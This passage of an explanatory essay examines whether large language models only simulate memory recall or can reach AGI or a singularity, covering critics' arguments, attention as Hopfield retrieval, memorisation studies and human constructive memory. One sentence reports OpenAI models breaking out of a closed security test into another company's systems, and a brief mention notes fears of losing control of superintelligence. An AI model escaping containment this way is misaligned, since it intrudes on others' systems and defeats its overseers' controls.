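# Can large language models reach general intelligence or a singularity, or do they only simulate memory recall?

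## What exactly is the claim, and what does it say about language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are LLMs with software around them. In a few years, such systems have gone from completing paragraphs to proving theorems, and people disagree about where this leads. Some company leaders think we already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Some go further and speak of a singularity, a point at which AI improves itself far beyond human intelligence and humans can no longer predict or control it.

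A common reply is that machine learning only imitates the way people recall things from memory. On this view a larger LLM is a larger and quicker memory, and no memory becomes a general intelligence by growing. The recall argument, as one might call it, runs like this:

1. Machine learning stores patterns from its training data and retrieves them.
2. Retrieval, however fast and accurate, is not general intelligence.
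3. Scaling a model up adds only speed and accuracy.
4. So no LLM will reach AGI or bring about a singularity.

Each premise can be false independently of the others, and each needs different evidence. Premise 1 is about what happens inside a network. Researchers can investigate it by examining networks and by giving them problems whose answers they cannot have stored. Premise 2 depends partly on what "general intelligence" means. Premise 3 is a forecast. Even if all three are true, the conclusion covers only systems that are purely scaled-up retrieval, so it may not apply if a developer adds a different kind of training. Refuting a premise would not show that LLMs will reach AGI, because they might fall short for a reason unrelated to recall.

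The argument has to use "pattern" in the same sense throughout, and it is easy to switch between two senses without noticing. In the narrow sense, a pattern is a particular passage or solved problem from the training data. Premise 2 is then easy to accept, since a system that can only reproduce solved problems can't solve a new one, but premise 1 becomes a bold claim about networks. In the broad sense, a pattern is any regularity, including the method for long division. Premise 1 is then close to trivial, but premise 2 is harder to defend, because a person who has learned long division also retrieves the method.

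### The best-known versions

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper's reason is that a language pairs forms with meanings, while the training data contain only the forms. Any coherence a reader finds in the output comes from the reader. This argument is more about meaning than about memory, and people often apply it too broadly. In a 2026 post titled *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender denies ever having called AI in general a stochastic parrot. She says she meant to make vivid what LLMs do when people use them to synthesise text.

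The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, instead compared ChatGPT to a compressed image file. Such a file discards detail to save space, and the program that displays it fills the gaps by averaging nearby points. In his account, ChatGPT fills gaps in text the same way, and its fabrications are compression errors that look plausible.

Chiang thought GPT-3 did more than repeat stored text, since most of the sums it got right do not appear anywhere on the Web. But its accuracy fell to ten per cent on five-digit numbers, apparently because it failed to carry the 1, and he concluded that it had a superficial approximation of arithmetic. He also granted that the best way to compress a million sums would be to work out the rules and write a calculator. His version of premise 1 is therefore a finding about one generation of models. He said the analogy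 would no longer apply if models started to produce text as good as their input, good enough to train new models on. Companies have gone some way towards meeting that condition. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, accept that models now generate some training data, though they stress that people still start and run the training.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what LLMs do as "universal approximate retrieval." In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argued that an LLM, unlike a database that returns exactly what someone put into it, reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so it cannot guarantee that it will reproduce a complete answer it has seen. He attributed both its apparent creativity and its errors to this process. He also acknowledged that it is hard to tell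 remembering from reasoning, in people as well as machines. For example, asking job candidates why manhole covers are round may have been informative at first, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions. He preferred to have an LLM propose plans and a separate verifier, a program that can check an answer, accept or reject them.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, has made the argument closest to the numbered one. In February 2024 he wrote that LLMs "work via memorization and interpolation", which is enough until one has to adapt to something new (quoted in Willison, 2024). That June he and Mike Knoop launched a competition built on puzzles that were meant to be unsolvable by memorisation. The competition's launch statement (ARC Prize, 2024) contains premises 1 to 3 almost in order: LLMs memorise patterns of reasoning and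 apply them in adjacent contexts, memorisation alone is not general intelligence, and "more scale will not enable LLMs to learn new skills". Chollet and Knoop called for new architectures or algorithms that would let a system learn while it works on a problem, and did not conclude that machines could never reach general intelligence. Six months later OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did well on the same kind of puzzle, and Chollet credited it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had not shown (quoted in Willison, 2024).

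All four versions of the claim describe particular LLMs from 2020 to 2024. Whether they also apply to later models depends on how developers build and run those models.

### How developers make an LLM

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it does this over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm measures how wrong the predictions were. The measure is the loss:

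L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), xₜ is the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens. The actual next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

The formula does not specify how the network arrives at its probabilities. Storing a famous speech word for word lowers the loss whenever the speech appears. A method for adding helps much more than stored sums do when the model has to predict the answer to a sum that occurs only once. The fact that the model "only predicts the next word" therefore does not settle whether premise 1 is true.

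Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. A user's text goes into the context window, which holds the text the model can use while it produces an answer and serves as its short-term memory. The model outputs probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed security test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter point out that the model involved was identical before and after.

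Kambhampati calls LLMs "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is an older kind of model that predicts a word from the few words before it, usually by counting how often each sequence occurred. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, worked from roughly 3,000 preceding tokens, so he describes it as a 3,001-gram model. This is a fair description of the model's inputs and outputs, but it is less helpful about how the model works inside. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power 14,000 possible sequences of that length, so almost any long prompt is new to the model, and no table of counts could cover them all. The disagreement behind premise 1 is about whether the network handles new prompts by blending examples or by carrying out a procedure.

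Pretraining is no longer the whole of it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers give the model problems with checkable answers, for instance a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each. A verifier accepts some and rejects others, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the steps in the accepted attempts become more likely. In the simplest case the aim is to maximise

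J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where x is the problem, y is an attempt that the model itself produced, E is the average over attempts, and r is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it does not. In pretraining the target is always the next token that somebody wrote. Here there need be no human solution to copy, and a correct attempt earns the reward even if it looks like nothing in the training text.

Developers usually use this kind of training to make a reasoning model, an LLM that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps go into the context window like any other text, so later tokens can build on them, and the model can use far more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one.

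Most serious use also involves a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes and memory between steps. The harness can greatly affect performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for the same OpenAI model, from September 2026, on puzzle games that come without instructions. The simpler harness carried forward only the notes the model saved. The other also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The best score rose from 62.7% with the first to 99.9% with the second.

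### The target has moved

When Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote, the leading example of a large language model was GPT-3, which was very nearly a pure text predictor. GPT-6 Astra is different. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes it as the product of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is work to make a model behave as its developers intend. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models played a significant part in supervising its training. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including planners and search algorithms.

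A model's weights are still fixed while it is in use, and pretraining is still the foundation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI pretrained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised processors, in its largest training run by far. A defender of the recall argument can say that reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining has already stored. This is a serious possibility, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence, because premise 3 in its original form is only about more data and more parameters.

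Another question is whether a model with a harness still counts as an LLM. If it does not, the recall argument may be sound for the bare network while leaving open what the whole system can do. Kambhampati made this distinction. He denied that LLMs could plan by themselves but was happy to rely on an LLM combined with a verifier. For anyone who wants to know whether current research leads to AGI, the combination seems more useful to ask about, because it is what people build and use.

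### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends only on what a system gets done, so a system that only recalled what it had memorized could in principle qualify if most paid work turned out to be routine enough. OpenAI now relies on the term less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes newer principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that focus more on the present.

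ARC Prize rejects that definition because it measures skill. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill at a task, so the score reveals little about how the system would handle a different one. He proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand (its priors), how much experience it needed, and how much the new situations differ from the old. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. If they started with the same priors, the first is much more intelligent by this measure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. This makes premise 2 almost true by definition, since pure retrieval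 acquires nothing new.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses a third standard. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, according to a report on his February talk in The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). The system must perform consistently, so excelling in some subjects does not make up for mistakes in simple ones. He also proposed an "Einstein test" of training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system could not recall the theory because it would not be in the training data. In February Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. Later in the year, *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he expected it within two to three years.

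The same system could meet one of these standards and fail another. It might do most office work but learn slowly, or learn new games quickly but be unable to produce a new theory of gravity. "LLMs will never reach AGI" is therefore at least three predictions, and the recall argument is most likely to hold for the ones about learning quickly and producing new theories.

### What people mean by a singularity

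The idea of a singularity goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he expected this machine to design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, quotes the passage and takes it to mean a step beyond AGI. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the word "singularity" its best-known sense in 1993. In the summary by Riemer and Peter, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, and progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer most associated with the term today, has instead described a moment when humans merge with AI through brain-computer links and become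 much smarter.

AGI and a singularity are separate claims, although people tend to announce them together. AGI could arrive without a singularity if a machine matched people at every mental task but sped up AI research only modestly, because experiments still took months and processors were still scarce. A singularity without AGI is at least conceivable too. A system could be superhuman at designing AI systems and poor at much else, and the loop in which AI does the work that produces better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, might run for some time before any system qualified as AGI. Kurzweil's merger need not involve an independent general intelligence. The conclusion of the recall argument therefore has two parts, and someone who accepts the part about AGI still needs a further argument for the part about a singularity.

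### The declarations of 2026

Altman made the first of the year's widely reported claims when he said, on a podcast released on July 25, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). The claim was less new than the headlines suggested, because he had written in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" (The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*).

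On September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In an account Siegler quotes, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, spoke of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". ARC Prize praised Astra's results that month but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

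On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted at the top of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Superintelligence is a third term, for AI that goes beyond human ability, and Musk did not specify which system he meant. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more cautious about timing. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports his view that superintelligence is arriving soon and that people could lose control of it. In May, Hassabis had placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. The same article reports that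 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses such talk as invention.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk the same day in a post reproduced by NDTV (2026). He contrasted the claim with the state of self-driving cars and robots and called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Riemer and Peter argue that Altman is wrong because today's systems have neither of the features in Vinge's definition. They also reject the idea that people and machines are advancing along a single scale of intelligence, so they see little sense in asking which is more intelligent.

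Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, thinks that neither AGI nor a singularity has arrived and that a singularity will not come this decade. His position is weaker than the recall argument in one important way, since he allows that superintelligence may well come some day. He also worries that people could fail to control it.

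## In what sense does a neural network recall things?

The recall argument has technical support. Two of a language model's main components have the mathematical form of a memory lookup. A theorem also shows that a network trained in the usual way approximately compares each new input with its training examples. And models reproduce some of their training text word for word.

### A memory made of connections

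An associative memory returns a whole stored pattern when given part of that pattern or something similar. The physicist John Hopfield described the best-known artificial one in 1982, originally as a model of memory in networks of neurons, according to *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*.

A Hopfield network consists of units that each take the value 1 or −1. A weight connects every pair of units, the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. To store a pattern p, one sets each weight to the product of the two entries it connects:

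wᵢⱼ = pᵢ · pⱼ

Units with equal entries get a weight of 1, and units with different entries get −1. To store several patterns, one adds up their products. For the single pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) the weights are:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Retrieval uses the update rule that *In Search of Dispersed Memories* sets out. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the connecting weight and adds up the results. It then becomes 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose the network receives (1, 1, 1, −1), in which the second entry is wrong:

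- Unit 1: −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so it stays at 1.
- Unit 2: −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so it changes to −1.
- Unit 3: 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so it stays at 1.
- Unit 4: −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, so it stays at −1.

One update restores the stored pattern, and further updates do not change it. Hopfield explained this with a quantity he called energy, E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, where x is the current state. In this example, the energy falls from 0 to −6. If the units update one at a time, the energy never rises, so the network always settles at some low point, and the storage rule puts low points at the stored patterns.

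The pattern is spread over all the weights. As side effects, the mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1) is just as stable, although nobody stored it, and patterns interfere with one another as their number grows. A classical network of d units can hold about 0.138d random patterns with small errors, so 1,000 units can hold about 138.

### Attention as retrieval

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a type of network that alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. At every position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token there. Each layer adds its output to this vector.

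An attention layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key and a value. The output at a position is

softmax(qKᵀ / √d)V

where K and V contain the keys and values of all the positions it can draw on, and d is the length of a key. The product qKᵀ gives every key a score, which is higher the better it matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Scores of 3, 0 and 0, for example, become shares of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

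Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that this is one retrieval step in a modern Hopfield network. Their version allows any numbers as entries, not just 1 and −1, and its update rule is

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

Here the columns of X are the stored patterns, ξ is the input pattern, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. If we replace ξ with the query and the stored patterns with the keys, set β to 1/√d, and multiply the result by one more learned matrix, we get the attention formula, apart from a small difference in how a standard transformer computes its values. The network can typically retrieve a pattern in one step if it is well separated from the rest, and the number of patterns it can hold grows exponentially with d. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) restates the equivalence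 and treats attention as a limiting case of a broader family of Hopfield networks.

So "retrieval" is an exact description of attention. I would not rest much of premise 1 on it, though.

The patterns an attention layer searches are vectors made from the text in the context window, not from the training data. If a user pastes in a contract written this morning, attention retrieves from that contract. The matrices learned in training determine what counts as a match and what gets passed on.

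Attention also seldom returns one pattern intact. A modern Hopfield network can retrieve a single pattern, an average of several similar ones, or an average of all stored patterns. When Ramsauer and colleagues examined trained transformers, they found that the first layers mostly averaged over all patterns and the higher layers over smaller groups.

### Feed-forward layers as a store of learned patterns

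Feed-forward layers fit the recall argument better, because their contents do come from training. They hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote such a layer as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where x is the vector at one position and f usually sets negative numbers to zero. This is nearly the attention formula again, but K and V are now fixed weights. Each row of K is a key that responds to some kind of input, and the matching row of V is what the layer adds to its output when that key responds.

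To find out what the keys respond to, the team sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 training texts that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the texts often shared only a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they tended to share a topic. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to phrases that break off in the middle of a time range.

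The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's highest-ranked next word matched the word that followed the key's top training example up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched.

A typical input activated hundreds of these memories in each layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's output was a mixture whose top prediction differed from that of every individual memory. The exceptions often involved very common words or very short inputs, and Geva and colleagues suggest that individual memories may store the most frequent patterns directly.

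Facts are the clearest case of real storage. Nobody can work out a stranger's date of birth from general principles, so a model must have stored it to recall it. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer on an artificial version of this task. The model must find the one marked token in a sequence and give its label from an arbitrary one-to-one table. Attention finds the token and the feed-forward layer supplies the label. For short sequences, the number of labels the model can learn grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights, which is the best possible rate. Longer sequences require more weights or more training examples.

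Recall is harder to locate in large models. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that facts are stored in feed-forward layers, evidence that attention matters more, and work that traces a single fact to a circuit of components across many layers.

### Training as comparison with stored examples

The most general argument for the recall view concerns training rather than any component. Consider one matrix W inside a network, which turns an input x into Wx. Each step of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, adds to W the product of an error signal eₜ and the input xₜ that the matrix received at that step. After training,

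Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ · x)

where W₀ is the matrix before training. The new input is compared with every input from training, and each contributes its error signal in proportion to the match. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) makes this point for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. It is attention over the whole training history, without the softmax.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended the idea to entire networks. A kernel machine is an older learning method that keeps its training examples and answers a new query by comparing it with them:

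y = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

K, the kernel, measures the similarity between the query x and the stored example xᵢ, and aᵢ determines how much that example counts. Domingos proved that gradient descent with very small steps leads to a model of this form, where b is the output of the untrained network. Two inputs count as similar if small changes to the weights affected the network's output for both in the same way during training. He concluded that the weights are effectively "a superposition of the training examples" and doubted that deep learning discovers new ways of representing data.

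Domingos points out limits to the theorem. In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients aᵢ are fixed, but here they depend on the query. The proof also assumes infinitesimal training steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives similar formulas for the training algorithms developers use, with realistic step sizes and a small error term, although its assumptions exclude some common network designs. It describes prediction as "kernel-weighted retrieval and aggregation" of stored features. It also stresses that the kernel changes during training, so a network learns what to treat as similar.

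This states premise 1 about as strongly as possible, but it is too broad. For example, a model with a single weight, y = wx, might start at w = 0 and train on one example, with input 1 and answer 2. Gradient descent moves w to 2, and the model now doubles any number. In Domingos's form, it compares the new input x with the stored input 1, finds a similarity proportional to x, and returns 2x. Given 1,000,000, it returns 2,000,000, although its only stored example is far from that input.

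The theorem therefore holds both for a network that has memorised a list of answers and for one that has learned a rule. Domingos does use it to predict that performance should fall off quickly as inputs move away from the training examples. But this distance is measured by a metric the network has learned, and he notes that points far apart in the ordinary sense can be close by that metric.

### How much do models memorise?

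Memorisation is hard to measure in ordinary text because a model can complete a sentence correctly without having seen it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random tokens. A model can learn nothing from random tokens except the tokens themselves, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation.

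Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. The models shared the design of GPT-2, an early LLM, and had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. The team calculated how many bits were needed to write down the data with the model's help and subtracted this from the data's full size in bits. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight, so a model with a million weights could store roughly 5,000 of the sequences.

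The exact number depends on the set-up, averaging 3.51 bits at the numerical precision used in most of the experiments and 3.83 at double that precision. Both are lower bounds, since training may not find the best way to store the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from experiments with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits when models memorise random labels. All these figures come from models far smaller than commercial ones.

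Even on a generous estimate, a model has little room for a copy of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. If the true capacity were ten times higher, it would still have only one bit for every 52 tokens. Such a model can memorise some passages, but for most of its training text it can keep only what many passages have in common.

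The same team repeated the experiment with real text. As the dataset grew, models memorised more individual sequences until the data exceeded their capacity. Memorisation of individual sequences then fell, and predictions on unseen text began to improve. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them. With the largest datasets, the models reproduced training sequences hardly more often than sequences they had never seen, so the remaining "extractions" were just good predictions. But the researchers had removed duplicates very carefully, and developers' data are rarely so clean. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that repetition drives memorisation, and that models can also assemble a memory from passages that only partly overlap.

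Larger public models memorise a noticeable amount. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models with open training data in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced exactly the next 32. StarCoder, a family of models trained on program code, did so for nearly 10% of the sequences, and the rate for the OLMo1 family was up to a hundred times lower. Within a family, the rate rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. This supports part of premise 3, since larger models are better at reciting. But more capable models did not have to recite a larger share of their training data. The OLMo3 models were more capable than OLMo2 models of the same size but had a lower rate, probably because they trained on more text.

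Exact matching also misses looser kinds of memory. Another approach is to alter a prompt slightly and see how much worse the answer gets. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o's completion of a Shakespeare poem collapsed after small changes, while its completion of a recent BBC text got worse gradually. The paper also applies this test to eight code models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder was very sensitive to changes on some benchmarks, which suggests memorisation, while QwenCoder was much less sensitive. The models showed little sensitivity on two benchmarks that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data. A large drop doesn't prove memorisation, though, because a model may also fail on the altered problem for lack of knowledge.

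### Where the description stops explaining

Suppose, then, that every layer of a network performs retrieval. It still does not follow that the network returns stored answers, because what one layer retrieves becomes part of the query for the next. Adding 47 and 38 takes two steps, and each can be a pure lookup. The table has one row for every combination of two digits and a carry:

1. Look up (7, 8, carry 0). The row says: write 5, carry 1.
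2. Look up (4, 3, carry 1). The row says: write 8, carry 0.

The answer is 85, which appears nowhere in the table. The table has only 200 rows, yet there are 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros. There are 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, and the same 200 rows handle each pair in twenty steps.

A feed-forward layer can hold this table if the input vector marks the first digit, the second digit and the carry, and each row has a key that scores one point for every part that matches. The right row scores 3 and every other row scores 2 or less, so subtracting 2 and setting negative results to zero leaves only the right row active. Its value, which the next layer reads, contains the digit to write and the new carry. The table would fill about a twentieth of one layer in the model that Geva and colleagues studied, which had 4,096 keys per layer.

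Real models show signs of such intermediate results. The values in the lower layers of that model did not correspond to likely next words, which would make sense if later layers use them as input. Geva and colleagues thought that lookup and addition alone could not easily explain the difference between lower and upper layers. In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) found a two-stage process in Llama-3, an open model from Meta. Examples in the prompt first narrow down the task, such as naming capitals, and the query "France" then picks out "Paris". The model is still recalling a fact, but the first stage has selected which operation to perform.

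Some programmable chips consist largely of small lookup tables wired together, but they run ordinary computations and can produce answers that nobody stored in them. What they can compute depends on how the tables connect and how many steps the chip can take. Similarly, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it produces a token. *Modern Hopfield Networks Require Chain-of-Thought to Solve NC¹-Hard Problems* (2024) concerns one such limit, which a model can get around by writing out intermediate steps.

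A trained model doesn't necessarily add by carrying. Training could equally produce a network that stores common sums and blends them to answer new ones, which is roughly what Chiang thought GPT-3 did. Both networks would consist of the same retrieval steps and satisfy Domingos's theorem. To tell them apart, researchers have to trace what the network does with a particular sum, or test it on sums it cannot have stored.

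## If it were all recall, would that rule out intelligence?

Premise 2 of the recall argument is that retrieval, however fast and accurate, is not general intelligence. The popular version adds that a language model does what human memory does, and that thinking is something else. This assumes that human recall is a kind of playback, but psychologists have had evidence against that since the 1930s.

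### What people do when they remember

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to read a short folk tale and then write it out from memory several times. LibreTexts' *Sir Frederick Bartlett’s studies* describes how he compared each person's successive versions, noting what they had added, dropped and changed. In his book *Remembering* (1932), he concluded that recall is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", built from a mass of organised past experience and a little outstanding detail. In the same passage, quoted on the web page *What I remember*, he wrote that the result is hardly ever exact and that exactness is not important.

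On Bartlett's evidence, the contrast that Kambhampati drew between LLMs and databases holds between people and databases too.

Experts' memory also depends on what they already know. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the board. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

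The master recognised familiar groups of four or five pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and had to keep only a few chunks in mind. He did not have a better memory in general, and he wasn't recalling whole games. In a follow-up with nine positions from published master games, he recognised four, but he placed 79% of the pieces correctly in the five he didn't recognise, compared with 83% in the four he did.

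Three players make a very small sample, and later work has found that experts do keep some advantage on random material. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for studies that probably went unpublished. They think a few small chunks turn up by chance even on a scrambled board, and experts are more likely to notice them.

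Chunks also help players choose moves. Chase and Simon cite Adriaan de Groot's earlier finding that masters consider no more moves than weaker players but are much better at coming up with the right ones to consider. Masters still have to work out where those moves lead, so retrieval is only part of chess skill. But it is a large part, and people don't generally consider masters less intelligent for relying on it.

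Memory also seems to supply the material for imagining things that have not happened. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, brain scans show that remembering one's past and imagining one's future engage the same core network, and that imagining engages many of its regions more strongly. As the review *Time in mind* explains it, Schacter and Addis (2007) proposed in *The cognitive neuroscience of constructive memory* that memory for events mainly provides details that people can recombine to simulate new events. This would explain why such memory makes so many errors, since a system suited to recombining details is less suited to reproducing them exactly.

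Overlap in a scan is fairly weak evidence, because one brain region can serve several purposes. Patients with brain damage provide stronger evidence. *The Hippocampus* reviews studies of people whose hippocampus, a structure important for memory, was damaged on both sides of the brain. They had severe difficulty recalling their past and imagining new experiences. Some could not even construct a fictitious scene unrelated to the future or their own lives.

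Addis later proposed that remembering and imagining are the same constructive process. *Remembering the Personal Past* sets out the causal theory of memory, which distinguishes the two by holding that a person remembers an event only if it left a lasting trace that helps produce the present memory. Either view is a problem for the recall argument. If Addis is right, recall can produce scenes that nobody has experienced, so saying that a system only recalls rules out very little. If the causal theory is right, recall is narrower, and a model that writes a proof absent from its training data is not recalling that proof, which counts against premise 1.

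Someone could still argue that reconstruction, chunks and recombination fall short of general intelligence. They would have to explain what is missing, such as deliberate search or lasting learning, because calling the process "recall" doesn't explain that.

### Do models remember as people do?

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave LLMs tests that psychologists use on people. Their main subject was GPT-4.1, now an old OpenAI model. It read 32 sentences, each placing a person in a location, then answered yes-or-no questions about who was where. Its accuracy was 99.1% when each person and location appeared once, but fell to 91.5% when each appeared twice, in different pairings. People show a similar pattern, known as the fan effect. The more facts they associate with an item, the harder it is to retrieve any one of them.

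A larger version used made-up objects and locations with up to 20 pairings each. GPT-4.1 still recognised nearly all the pairs it had read, but the share of new combinations it wrongly accepted rose from 17% to 53%.

In other tests, the models behaved less like people. After reading "bed", "rest" and "tired", people often falsely remember reading "sleep". GPT-4.1 falsely recognised 11% of such related words, compared with 5% of other new words, and two smaller open models falsely recognised none. People also recall the beginning and end of a list best. GPT-4.1 didn't show this pattern, but it recognised every word in its 12-word lists, so the test could hardly have revealed one. Cao and colleagues count GPT-4.1's lower accuracy on longer lists as a similarity to people, but they also note that human recognition, as opposed to free recall, hardly declines with list length under careful controls.

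The lists were in the context window throughout, so these experiments tested the model's short-term memory, not what it stored in training. The results support a loose comparison with human recognition memory, but "imitates human recall" overstates even that similarity.

### A machine that looks everything up

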